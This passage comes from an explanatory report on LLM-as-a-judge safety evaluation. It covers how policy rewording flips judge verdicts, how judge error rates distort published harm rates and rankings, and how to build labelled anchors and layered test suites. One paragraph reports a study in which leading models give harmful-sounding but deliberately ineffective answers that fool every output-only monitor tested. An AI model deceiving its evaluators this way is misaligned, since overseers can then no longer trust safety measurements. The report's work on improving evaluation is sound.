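Weng and colleagues tested judges against both requirements. The judges read records of AI agents' actions from two public benchmarks, ASSEBench and R-Judge, and labelled each record safe or unsafe. They applied a policy of six rules on matters such as fraud, illegal activity and the sharing of user data. The table applies the study's rewrites to a clause that might appear in a harassment policy: "The chatbot must not insult a person unless that person has agreed."

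| Change | Example | Correct effect on verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | "Unless a person has agreed, that person must not be insulted by the chatbot." | None |
| Synonyms | "The chatbot is prohibited from insulting a person unless that person has consented." | None |
| Exception first | "Where a person has agreed, insults are acceptable. Without agreement, they are a violation." | None |
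| Irrelevant notes | "[Version 2.3, reviewed in October.]" appears above the clause | None |
| Weaker obligation | "Must not" becomes "should avoid" | Some may change to "safe" |
| Safe case first | "The chatbot behaves properly when it checks for agreement first. Insults without agreement are unsafe." | Borderline cases may change |
| Strict to lenient | "Any insult is a violation" becomes "Only clear and serious insults are violations" | Cases between the two thresholds change to "safe" |

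### Equivalent wording

Human annotators certified that the rewrites of sentence structure, synonyms and exceptions kept the policy's meaning. The table shows the excess flip rate for each type of rewrite, then the share of verdicts that changed between a strict and a lenient policy. GPT-5.6-sol is much larger than the other four models.

| Judge | Jitter | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Exception first | All three | Strict to lenient |
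|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Across the three equivalent rewrites, the four small judges had excess flip rates of 1.1% to 7.6%. Chance could explain only the lowest figure. Moving exceptions to the front of the policy had the largest effect on Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, although the 95% interval for DeepSeek's 9.1% runs from about 3% to 15%. Gemini was most sensitive to changes in sentence structure, but its figures leave out many unreadable outputs.

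In one case where rewording the policy flipped DeepSeek's verdict, an agent had found a public health article and republished it on a blog. DeepSeek labeled this safe under the original policy, matching the human labels. It also labeled it safe when only the policy's sentence structure changed, describing the task as harmless retrieval and paraphrasing. When synonyms replaced some of the policy's words, it labeled the same record unsafe because the agent had not checked the article's copyright. It gave a similar reason when the policy's exceptions came first. Weng and colleagues suggest that surface cues in the policy led the judge to a different interpretation, but a single case can't establish the cause.

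These failures also occurred in easier cases. ASSEBench has two human labels for each record, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient one. Weng and colleagues call a record clear if the labels agree and ambiguous if they don't. On clear records, the small judges' excess flip rates were still between 2.7% and 6.5%.

GPT-5.6-sol showed no excess flips, meaning that rewording the policy changed its verdicts no more often than rerunning it with the same wording. The study could have missed a small effect, because it compared each rewrite with the majority verdict of three runs, which can hide a point or two of excess in a judge with high jitter. Weng and colleagues also criticize this judge because 31% of its flips occurred on clear records under equivalent wording. This is weak evidence of a wording problem, because the figure includes flips due to jitter. About two thirds of the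 labelled records were clear and three of the five main kinds of rewrite were equivalent, so an even spread would put about 40% of flips in this group.

A judge's sensitivity also depends on the policy. Under a second policy with a different structure, GPT-5.4-mini's excess went from the lowest among the small judges to the highest, at 6.1%, while Claude Haiku's fell to 0.5%. The company therefore can't assume that a judge with stable published results will be equally stable under the company's own harassment policy.

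Irrelevant administrative notes changed 2.5% to 10.5% of the small judges' verdicts. After subtracting jitter, the effect is roughly 0 to 4 percentage points. However, 35 of the 43 changes were from "safe" to "unsafe", which suggests that the notes made the policy seem stricter.

### Strict and lenient policies

Besides having different thresholds, the strict policy told the judge to answer "unsafe" when in doubt, and the lenient one told it to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases. Switching from strict to lenient changed between 32% and 70.5% of the small judges' verdicts. All but one of those 398 changes were from "unsafe" to "safe", so the judges were responding to the policy.

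Weng and colleagues' figures for the strict and lenient policies don't support their conclusion that judges react to meaningful changes and meaningless rewrites "with comparable strength" and can't tell them apart. After subtracting jitter, switching between the policies changed more than four times as many of Gemini's verdicts as the equivalent rewrites did, and Gemini had the lowest ratio of any judge. For DeepSeek, the ratio is about 19. Switching policies still had at least three times the effect of each judge's most disruptive equivalent rewrite.

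The claim fits smaller changes of meaning better. Weakening "must not" to "should avoid" produced excess flip rates between −2.5% and 6.1% in the small judges, and putting the safe case first produced rates between 0.5% and 9.7%. These are similar to the rates for equivalent wording. But a slight change in a rule may correctly change the verdict on only a few records, so similar rates don't prove that the judges failed to distinguish the two kinds of change.

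The judges may have overreacted to the lenient policy. People gave each clear record the same label under strict and lenient standards, yet the small judges changed their verdicts on 30% to 68% of these records, not much less than the 34% to 78% they changed on ambiguous ones. The human labels follow ASSEBench's standards, which may differ from the study's two policies, so some of the changes could be correct. Still, the pattern suggests the judges responded partly to the policy's general tone. Weng and colleagues require a judge's response to be proportional to the change in threshold, but their summary measure for this test covers only the direction of the response.

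### Twelve prompts for the same benchmark

Zhang studied how the wording of a judge prompt affects a benchmark's headline figure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged replies from six chatbots using the 12 HarmBench prompts described earlier. The prompts came in four types, with three wordings of each. They asked the judge either to check a reply claim by claim or to assess it as a whole, with or without an expert persona. All 12 defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the requested behaviour.

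The measured harmful rate of one chatbot, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording within a single prompt type changed the rate by up to 20.1 percentage points. For example, it was 20.3% when the system prompt began "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness" and 37.5% when another prompt of the same type began "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content". GPT-4.1's rate varied much less, from 3.2% to 5.2%.

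The wording also changed some rankings. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was both the judge and one of the six chatbots, looked safer than GLM-5 under one prompt (5.8% against 7.9%) and less safe under another (16.8% against 15.0%). DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under every prompt, so large differences between chatbots persisted.

Zhang ran the judge once per prompt and did not measure jitter. But jitter is unlikely to explain a 20-point shift, because random changes in both directions would largely cancel out. The third wording also gave the highest average rate in all four prompt types.

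Copyright cases accounted for much of the variation. The share of copyright replies judged harmful varied by 39.6 points across the judge prompts, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. The overall rate, averaged across the six chatbots, ranged from about 6% to 18% depending on the prompt. A quarter of the requests concerned copyright, so those cases could account for about 10 points of the 12-point difference. Zhang suggests that people could reasonably disagree about whether some of these replies, such as paraphrases of protected text, are harmful. The definition of harm also fits copyright poorly, because a reply that reproduces a song's lyrics doesn't give actionable information in any ordinary sense.

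The average harmful rate for harassment was 0% and stayed the same when the judge's instructions were reworded. There were no positive verdicts for a new wording to change, so this result is no evidence that judges of harassment are stable.

Unlike Weng and colleagues, Zhang did not have people certify that the prompts were equivalent. The paper prints the system prompts but not the full user messages, so readers can't fully check whether they were. *JudgeSense* withdrew an earlier version of its benchmark partly because its prompts were not all equivalent. One had reversed the meaning of the answers, which inflated the measured disagreement for every judge. Zhang's study also has no human labels, so it can't show whether 13.3% or 37.5% is closer to the truth.

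The rebuilt benchmark provides more evidence that wording matters, although its tasks concern general quality and factual accuracy, not safety. It compared 25 judges' agreement across two wordings with their agreement when the same wording was repeated. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The effect was about three times as large for ratings from 1 to 5 as for any other task, so a harassment score may be more sensitive to wording than a yes-or-no verdict.

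The numbers assigned to rubric levels can also affect a judge's scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of the levels but kept their definitions, so that a level once numbered 5 might become 1. The researchers converted the scores back to the original scale and found that the change had affected every judge to some degree.

Alloula and colleagues got a more reassuring result when they gave 13 judges three rewordings of a safety prompt, as most judges' accuracy stayed about the same. This is compatible with Zhang's finding, because individual verdicts can flip while overall accuracy stays steady. Alloula's data also had no copyright category, and Zhang's rates changed little outside copyright.

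### Policies that conflict with a judge's own standards

Alloula and colleagues mainly studied whether judges follow a policy that differs from what they learned in training. Their judges included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three models built for safety classification. In the main experiments, the judges assessed users' requests. The results were broadly similar when they assessed chatbots' replies.

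Removing the safety definition from the prompt changed average accuracy by no more than about 0.02. The judges' own standards were apparently close to the definition, so a normal accuracy test could not show whether they had used it. The researchers then tried two definitions that conflicted with those standards:

- One treated all content about self-harm as safe and all sexual content as unsafe.
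- The other treated any mention of a listed topic as unsafe, even neutral information. A request for self-harm support resources would therefore be unsafe.

On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts, when human labels implied that more than 15% should have changed. The expected figure assumes that the judges were right to begin with, which they often weren't. For example, a judge that had already flagged a neutral request would not need to change its verdict under the stricter definition. But accuracy also fell, from 67.2% under the original definition to 57.5% and 54.1% under the new ones. This measure gives equal weight to safe and unsafe requests, so guessing would score 50%.

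The judges could usually follow an unfamiliar definition when it had nothing to do with safety. When the prompt defined any mention of a ball sport as unsafe, most judges correctly classified more than 95% of a set of texts about sports and other harmless topics. Some still had trouble when the definition conflicted with their training. Under the same definition, the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere, wrongly flagged 15% to 45% of the multilingual requests, none of which mentioned sports.

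Removing the idea of safety from the task also helped. Alloula and colleagues kept the rules the same but asked the judges to answer "category 1" or "category 2" instead of "unsafe" or "safe". The judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the new definitions, and accuracy under the self-harm and sexual content definition rose from 57.5% to 68.1%. But under the stricter definition, the neutral labels reduced accuracy from 68.4% to 49.4% when the data included chatbots' replies.

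Extra context also had a limited effect. The researchers wrote explanations for 194 English requests that contained slang or referred to events after July 2024. The explanations raised the average F1 score, which combines precision with the share of harmful items found, by 0.06 on a 0-to-1 scale. They gave no consistent benefit on the multilingual requests, where judges kept more than 70% of their verdicts. Most of the judges probably knew the regional terms already, so keeping a verdict is not necessarily a fault. Verdicts changed more often when a request contained rare words. Irrelevant explanations had little effect on performance.

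These results seem to conflict with the large changes between strict and lenient policies in Weng and colleagues' study. This may be because a judge can follow an instruction to lean towards "safe" without making much use of the individual rules, but it has to use them to classify content correctly when self-harm content is now safe and sexual content is not.

### How a judge can have both faults

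A judge can overreact to how a policy is written while missing changes in what it means. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) found both faults in DynaGuard-8B, a small model trained to apply custom lists of rules. When they deleted only the rule that a harmful message had broken, the correct verdict became "safe", but the model switched its verdict in just 36% of cases. When they changed only the order of the rules, the model's average accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%.

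Explicit reasoning may help with both problems. Qwen3-4B, a general model of about half the size, switched correctly in 82% of the deletion tests when it reasoned before answering, and in 64% when it didn't. When it reasoned, shuffling the rules did not reduce its accuracy, although some verdicts changed. The study did not measure jitter, so chance may explain some of those changes.

A numerical example shows how the faults can coexist. Suppose the harassment judge bases its score mostly on its own idea of harassment, and the policy only adjusts it:

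| Draft | Change to the policy | Score before | Score after | Correct verdict after | Judge's verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mild insult to Khadija | More formal wording, same meaning | 0.52 | 0.48 | Harassing | Safe |
| A severe insult to a character in a novel | New rule that fictional insults don't count | 0.90 | 0.70 | Safe | Harassing |

The new rule moved the score five times as far as the formal wording did, but only the formal wording changed a verdict. A judge can therefore make both kinds of error even if it responds more strongly to meaning than to wording, as the small judges did when the policy switched from strict to lenient. The example also suggests that wording matters most when a score is close to the threshold. Weng and colleagues found flips on clear records too, but a case that is clear to people may still score close to the judge's threshold.

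A judge can also interpret a reply correctly and then apply the rule backwards. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested judges on customer support conversations in Korean, using rubrics that stated the same requirement with and without a negation. Negated rules reduced agreement, more so in Korean than in English. In one case, a judge correctly identified the relevant behaviour but gave the opposite of the verdict the rule required. Comparing the judge's verdicts under the two versions of the rule can reveal this kind of mistake, which its explanation alone would not have revealed.

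The company could change one rule at a time to test whether a judge follows the content of a policy and not just its tone. If the company adds an exception for fiction, the judge should change its verdicts on insults to invented characters but not on insults to real colleagues. The company has to know which verdicts ought to change, because a mistake about this can make the judge look less responsive than it is.

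Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed the criteria for judging medical replies and expected every verdict to reverse. The judge, a small model (Qwen2.5-7B), reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one chatbot and 32.2% for another. That probably reflects a real weakness, but some unchanged verdicts may have been correct. For example, a reply that never mentions a drug would fail both a rule that it must recommend the drug and a rule that it must warn against it.

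The problem is more serious in a study of content moderation. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) asked two small models to remove or allow 500 texts, first without a policy and then with a more permissive or more restrictive one. With the restrictive policy on medical misinformation, Llama 3.1 8B changed only 10.2% of the verdicts that the researchers classed as conflicting with the policy. However, they included every text the model had originally allowed, even accurate medical claims that the policy also allows. The model was right to leave those verdicts unchanged, so the 10.2% understates how well it followed the policy.

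## How judge errors alter the reported safety figure

A judge's mistakes change the percentage that a developer publishes, and its two error rates determine by how much. Let p be the true share of harmful replies and q the share that the judge flags. FNR is the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate. The judge flags the harmful replies it doesn't miss, plus some of the safe ones:

q = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR

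For HarmBench's judge, Eiras and colleagues measured an FNR of 12% and an FPR of 22% on ordinary replies, and 36% and 14% on the same replies retold as stories. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's replies are harmful:

- Ordinary style: 0.10 × 0.88 + 0.90 × 0.22 = 28.6%
- Story style: 0.10 × 0.64 + 0.90 × 0.14 = 19.0%

If the chatbot switched to telling stories, its measured harm rate would fall by a third with no change in actual harm. The measured rates before and after the switch are both far too high. Even in the stories, where the judge misses over a third of the harm, false alarms outnumber misses because there are nine safe replies for every harmful one.

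False positives and false negatives cancel out when the true rate of harm, p, equals FPR / (FPR + FNR). For HarmBench's judge, this happens at a true rate of 65% in the ordinary style and 28% in the story style. The judge overstates harm below that point and understates it above. The company's harassment judge has an FNR of 40% and an FPR of about 1%, so its errors cancel out at 2.6%. The reviewers' figure of 5% is above that point, so the judge's figure is lower, at 4%.

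Errors also make real improvements look smaller. If the chatbot's true rate halved from 10% to 5%, the figure for ordinary replies would fall only from 28.6% to 25.3%. Each point of real change moves the figure by 1 − FNR − FPR points, here 0.66. This quantity, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and safe replies at the same rate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge can have high accuracy but a low J, for example if it labels every reply safe.

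### Working back to the true rate

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

p = (q − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

For the ordinary replies, the correction gives (0.286 − 0.22) / 0.66, or 10%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

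The correction works only with error rates measured on similar replies. Applying the ordinary rates to the story figure of 19.0% gives an impossible −4.5%. For the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues report average unsafe rates of 11.08% without attacks and 18.65% with them, but their judges wrongly flagged 37.9% of the acceptable replies that people had labelled. If that error rate applied to the whole benchmark, the judges would have flagged at least 37.9% of all replies. The correction therefore gives impossible results here too, −59% and −42%. The labelled replies were probably harder to judge than the rest, so their error rates can't be used to correct the benchmark's headline figures.

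Even suitable error rates are estimates. Eiras and colleagues measured theirs on 50 harmful and 50 safe replies. If the judge flagged 143 of 500 new replies (28.6%), Lee and colleagues' formula would give a 95% interval of 0% to 24% for the true share of harmful replies. If the judge flagged the same share of a million replies, the upper limit would fall only to 23%, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 100 replies used to measure the error rates.

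*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares this correction with prediction-powered inference (PPI), which doesn't need separate error rates. People label a random sample of the judged replies, and the developer calculates how far the judge's harmful rate exceeds theirs in that sample, then subtracts the difference from the judge's rate on all replies. Suppose the judge flags 28.6% of 10,000 replies. In a random sample of 100, it flags 29 and people find 11 harmful. The difference is 18 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 10.6%.

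A refinement called PPI++ starts with the human flag rate in the sample, then adjusts it for any difference between the judge's flag rates in the sample and in the full set. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is less informative.

The table shows the approximate 95% margin of error for a true rate of 10%, with 100 random labels and a very large number of judged replies. The calculation uses the published variance formulas and the error rates that Eiras and colleagues measured on ordinary replies.

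| Method | HarmBench's judge | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| People's labels alone | ±5.9 points | ±5.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±12.1 | ±7.1 |
| PPI | ±8.2 | ±6.2 |
| PPI++ | ±5.3 | ±4.5 |

Only PPI++ does better than using the 100 labels without the judge. Similarly, when Lee and colleagues tested the Rogan–Gladen correction on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' replies, none of their seven judges was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. By their formula, if 10% of replies are harmful, a judge must correctly classify about 93% of harmful replies and about 93% of safe ones before the correction is worth using.

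PPI is biased if the share of harmful replies in the labelled sample differs from that in the full set, while the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. For example, in a sample with 50 harmful and 50 safe replies, HarmBench's judge flags 55, an excess of only 5 points. Subtracting that from 28.6% would give 23.6% instead of 10%.

### How a ranking can reverse

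If a judge has the same error rates on two chatbots, and J is above zero, the expected figures put them in the right order, although the gap between them shrinks. Unequal error rates can reverse the order. Suppose chatbot A writes in the ordinary style and 10% of its replies are harmful, while chatbot B tells stories and 20% of its replies are harmful. HarmBench's judge would report:

| | True rate | Reported rate | Corrected with A's error rates | Corrected with each chatbot's own error rates |
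|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 10% | 28.6% | 10% | 10% |
| Chatbot B | 20% | 24.0% | 3% | 20% |

Chatbot B looks safer although it is twice as harmful, and it would still look safer until its true rate reached 29%. Correcting both figures with the same error rates widens the false gap from 4.6 to 7 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this reversal in real data. Mistral Large judged whether two models answered biology exam questions correctly. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same judge error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's.

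Labelling each model's answers separately helped but did not solve the problem. The Rogan–Gladen estimate then had an interval from about −64 to +53 points. PPI++ put the right model ahead, but by 14.9 points, three times the true gap. On maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the difference in J could have been due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. A developer therefore can't assume that shared error rates are safe for a close comparison just because a test finds no clear difference between the two models' rates. These effects may differ in size in safety judging, but the arithmetic is the same.

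### Testing judges on replies that another judge flagged

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much worse accuracy than Eiras and colleagues did. The researchers sent 100 requests from HarmBench to four open models, either directly or through one of four attack methods. An automatic judge called StrongREJECT scored the replies, and people labelled only the ones it flagged as harmful. This produced 6,642 labels on a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), where 3 or above counted as harmful.

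People rated 1,437 of these replies harmful, which is 22%. The paper swaps the percentages, giving 78% harmful and 22% harmless. It also reports that the number of replies falls with each step up the scale, so the top three of the five levels can't contain more than 60% of them.

The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the labelled replies, half of them harmful, so guessing would score 50%. HarmBench's judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to direct requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. On Llama's replies, a judge called JailJudge scored a harmful reply higher than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

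These results describe a hard subset, because the StrongREJECT filter left out most of the easy refusals. Suppose 500 of 10,000 replies are harmful, and the filter flags 400 of them along with 1,400 safe ones. A second judge that correctly classifies half of the flagged replies and 99% of the others would have an overall accuracy of 90%.

The design can't give an overall false negative rate either. In this example, people never see the 100 harmful replies that the filter missed. If the second judge catches 200 of the other 400, its detection rate for all 500 could be anything from 40% to 60%.

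The study is more informative about attack success rates, because flagged replies count as successes. The researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people considered harmful. Several rates fell considerably, and in one comparison the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected one. That attack samples up to 10,000 replies per request, so a judge has many chances to flag a safe reply by mistake. Even if a judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in 1,000, a model that gave only safe replies would have a 63% chance of at least one recorded "success" in 1,000 tries. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first.

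Multiplying the reported figure by precision removes false alarms but doesn't add the harm the judge missed. In the first example with HarmBench's judge, precision is 0.088 / 0.286, or 31%, so the corrected figure is 8.8%, below the true 10%.

Some of the apparent errors may also arise because the judge and the people who labelled the replies define "harmful" differently. The labellers assessed whether the model tried to comply, so instructions that wouldn't work could still count as harmful. A judge that looks for usable help would disagree with that label while applying its own policy correctly. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a study of judges that check answers against source documents, found an extreme case of this mismatch. The labels covered only one planted error per answer, but the judges could flag any error. When people reviewed 25 apparent false positives, they found that 22 were real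 errors of another kind, two were labelling mistakes and one was unclear.

### When several judges agree

A developer without labels can't count on several judges to correct one another, because the judges can make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges' verdicts on some requests were nearly unanimous but usually wrong. Three judges were each 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on replies that all the other judges got wrong. If their errors had been independent, their accuracy would have stayed about the same.

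*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that judges' errors were also correlated outside safety. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges.

When judges share errors, counting each vote as separate evidence can make a result look statistically significant when it isn't. In one example from Hossain and colleagues, ten judges each compared the same 100 pairs of replies. Treating the 1,000 votes as independent gave z = 2.03, above the usual significance threshold of 1.96, but treating each pair as one observation gave z = 1.52. Giving the judges different prompt styles did not eliminate their shared errors.

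Disagreement between judges is still useful. The company could first send reviewers the replies on which its judges disagree, as long as it also checks some on which they agree.

### What consistency tests cannot show

One judge can also be consistently wrong. Suppose the harassment judge responds to how hostile a message sounds, not to whether it demeans or threatens anyone. It would pass many of the tests in the catalogue of relations:

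| Change to the draft | Correct verdict after the change | Verdict of a judge that follows tone |
|---|---|---|
| A paraphrase keeps the insult | Harassing | Harassing |
| A blank line separates the sentences | Harassing | Harassing |
| "You idiot" disappears | Safe | Safe |
| A second insult follows the first | Harassing | Harassing |
| A politely worded threat replaces the insult | Harassing | Safe |
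| "I was an idiot to set two deadlines" replaces the insult | Safe | Harassing |

The last two tests expose the fault because they separate tone from harm. But whoever writes them has to recognize that the polite message is a threat and that the harsh word is aimed at its own author, which in effect means labelling the messages.

Other harms may require specialist knowledge to judge. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) found that some leading models answer harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but is subtly wrong or otherwise harmless in practice. These replies fooled every monitor the team tested that reads only a model's output, and more capable models were better at producing them. Paraphrasing such a reply or changing its layout would leave it just as convincing, so a judge could wrongly flag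 every version and still pass the invariance tests.

Whether those verdicts are errors depends on what the metric measures. If it measures a model's willingness to help with harmful requests, a harmful-sounding attempt may deserve to count, and the people labelling replies in *A Coin Flip for Safety* did count such attempts. If it measures usable help, each of these replies is a false positive that would make the model look more dangerous than it is. The figure might also stay the same if a developer later made the model more honest and its harmful replies started to work.

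Statistics that measure a judge's internal consistency can also miss its leniency. For the science answers described earlier, Zhu calculated KR-20, a common measure of how consistently the points on a checklist rank the answers, and got 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. Yet the judge had credited answers with 10.4% of the points they lacked and rejected only 0.1% of the points they contained. This leniency showed up only when Zhu compared the judge's verdicts with the correct ones.

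### Labelled anchor cases

A labelled anchor is a test case for which people have already established the correct verdict. The company's anchors could include polite threats, harmless uses of rude words, and ordinary safe and unsafe replies. If the judge labels a polite threat safe, the company knows the verdict is wrong, even if the judge gives the same verdict for every paraphrase of the threat.

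Anchors also make metamorphic tests more informative. The label shows which verdict was wrong when the verdict flips, and whether the judge was right or wrong both times when it doesn't. A paraphrase can inherit the original's label if reviewers have certified that it preserves the meaning. Twenty anchors with five certified paraphrases each would give the company 120 labelled cases, although cases from the same anchor are not independent.

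Anchors chosen because they are difficult shouldn't supply the error rates for correcting the published figure. That calls for a random sample, which can include more of the replies that the judge flagged as long as it also includes unflagged ones. Suppose reviewers read all 20 of the company's flagged replies and a random 100 of the 480 unflagged ones. They find 15 harassing replies in the first group and two in the second. The estimated total is

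15 + 480 × 2/100 = 24.6

or 4.9% of the 500 replies. The 95% interval for the two misses in 100 runs from about 0.2% to 7%, which puts the overall rate between roughly 3% and 10%. All of this uncertainty comes from the unflagged replies, so reading more of those is the best use of the reviewers' time. Had they read only the flagged replies, they would have found 15 and concluded that the rate was 3%.

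### When qualified people disagree

All these corrections treat the human labels as true. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where more than one label is reasonable. It recommends letting reviewers select every answer they consider defensible instead of forcing them to choose one.

Suppose ten reviewers read "Even a beginner would have finished by now." Three consider it harassing, three consider it harmless, and four think either verdict is defensible. If the form allows only one answer and those four choose "not harassing", that becomes the majority label, and a judge that flags the message is wrong. If the four can select both answers, seven of the ten accept "harassing", and flagging the message is reasonable.

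Guerdan and colleagues used simulations to measure how much the rating form matters. With a single rating per item, the decision differed from that of the whole population of reviewers on 30% of items. Collecting three ratings instead of one improved the choice of judge more than anything else they varied. One rating with a "maybe" option was about as useful as three without it.

They then compared five models as judges of toxicity in online comments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed most often with the majority label. However, if 30% of the people who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic", Sonnet's decisions matched people's on 55% of the comments, against 84% for Mistral Small. If none of them would have accepted "toxic", Sonnet matched on 61% and Mistral Small on 6%. The dataset contains only forced choices, so it can't show which assumption is right. The company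 would need to collect every answer people find acceptable from the start.

Reviewers sometimes disagree because the policy has a gap, such as not mentioning sarcasm. The company should then add a rule and label the cases again. If reviewers understand the rule and still disagree, the reply shouldn't serve as an anchor with a single correct verdict. The company can still include it in the published figure by giving a range. For example, if reviewers agree that 25 of the 500 replies are harassing and disagree about another 15, the human figure is 5% to 8%. A judge's figure of 6% would fall within that range, but the judge should still flag the 25 clear cases.

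## Running the tests during development and reporting the results

Reviewers can't relabel hundreds of replies every time someone edits the judge prompt. The company with the harassment metric can instead divide its tests into three layers, running the cheap ones often and the expensive ones rarely. The sizes below are examples:

| Layer | When it runs | Cases | Judge calls | Condition for passing |
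|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser tests | Every code change | About 25 canned outputs and prompt checks | 0 | All pass |
| Small live set | Any change to the prompt, policy, model version, parser or threshold, and once a week | 24 anchors in five forms; 6 drafts under two policies | 132 | No new confirmed failure; at most one unreadable output |
| Full suite | Before the company publishes a figure | 300 replies in five forms; 200 reversal pairs; 100 drafts under two policies | 2,100 | Limits set in advance for each kind of test |

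The parser tests should include outputs from real judges. When Usami and colleagues ran the model Devstral Small 2 locally, 211 of its 612 outputs (34%) were in Markdown code fences, the marks that set off a block of code. Their parser accepted only bare JSON, so it rejected all 211. The parser tests should also check that the policy, the request and the whole reply are in the right places in the finished prompt.

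The small live set has 24 anchors, half harassing and half safe. They include polite threats, rude words the writer aims at himself, rude requests with polite replies, and a long reply with an insult at the end. The judge reads each anchor twice unchanged, then with a new layout, as a paraphrase, and after an edit that should reverse the verdict. It also reads six insults to invented characters under two policies, one that prohibits them and one that allows them. If only the parser or the threshold has changed, the company can apply the new version to saved outputs without calling the model. The company also runs the tests weekly because a provider may update a model without changing its name.

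Some of these cases will fail by chance. If each of the 132 verdicts had a 5% chance of being wrong, only about 0.1% of runs would have no failures. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *Mubric*, a tool that writes rubrics, by evaluating each apparent failure three more times and taking the majority result. With that rule, about 95% of the company's runs would have no confirmed failures. The rule also hides some real faults, because a case that the judge gets wrong half the time would count as a failure only a quarter of the time. The company should therefore record how many cases failed on the first attempt as well.

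The pass condition refers to *new* failures because the company may have decided to accept some of the judge's known weaknesses for now. *PromptOps* (2026) warns that revising a prompt to correct known failures can break cases the judge used to handle well. If a new prompt fixes three anchors and breaks one, someone should read the broken one before accepting the prompt. If the policy has changed, the company has to update the expected verdicts before the run.

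For the full suite, the company takes 300 of the replies behind its published figure. The judge evaluates each reply twice unchanged, then once with a new layout, once as a paraphrase, and once under an equivalent wording of the policy. As calculated earlier, 300 items give about an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point excess flip rate for a single relation. For the reversal pairs, the company removes an insult from 100 drafts and adds one to another 100, and the judge must get at least 90 right in each group. A judge with a true success rate of 80% would have a 0.6% chance of reaching 90 in one group. A judge with a true rate of exactly 90% would fall short 42% of the time, so a judge needs a true rate above 90% to pass reliably.

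Published studies give a rough idea of how many calls these tests take and what they cost. Dev and colleagues count one call per changed case, or 80 calls for eight tests on ten items. If writing, checking and judging a case each take one call, the first run would need 240 calls, and later runs, which repeat only the judging, would need 80. Weng and colleagues used eight calls per item, three with the original policy and five with rewrites, or 1,600 calls for 200 items. Short calls are cheap. In their largest experiment, Usami and colleagues made 2,910 calls and used about 2.5 million tokens, which would cost roughly $13 at the prices Dev and colleagues list for Claude Opus 4.5. Long agent records and written reasoning cost more.

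People's time is likely to be the larger expense. Someone should check the 300 paraphrases and 200 edited drafts in the full suite, which would take about 17 hours at two minutes each.

### Testing the tests on broken judges

A judge may pass a test suite only because the suite is weak. Mutation testing, a method from software engineering, measures how well a suite detects faults. In the classic procedure, described in *Test vs Mutant* (2026), developers deliberately make small changes to the code to create faulty versions called mutants, then run the tests on each one. The mutation score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail.

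Suppose a mutant of the harassment metric replaces "score > 0.5" with "score ≥ 0.5". Only a test with a score of exactly 0.5 can detect it. If no such test exists, the mutant survives and the developer knows which test to add. Some mutants can't be detected because they behave exactly like the original. If the judge gives scores to one decimal place, "score ≥ 0.51" and "score > 0.5" always produce the same verdict. The developer should leave such mutants out of the mutation score.

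The company can apply the method to its small live set by running it on deliberately broken judges:

| Broken judge | What it would still pass | Case that should catch it |
|---|---|---|
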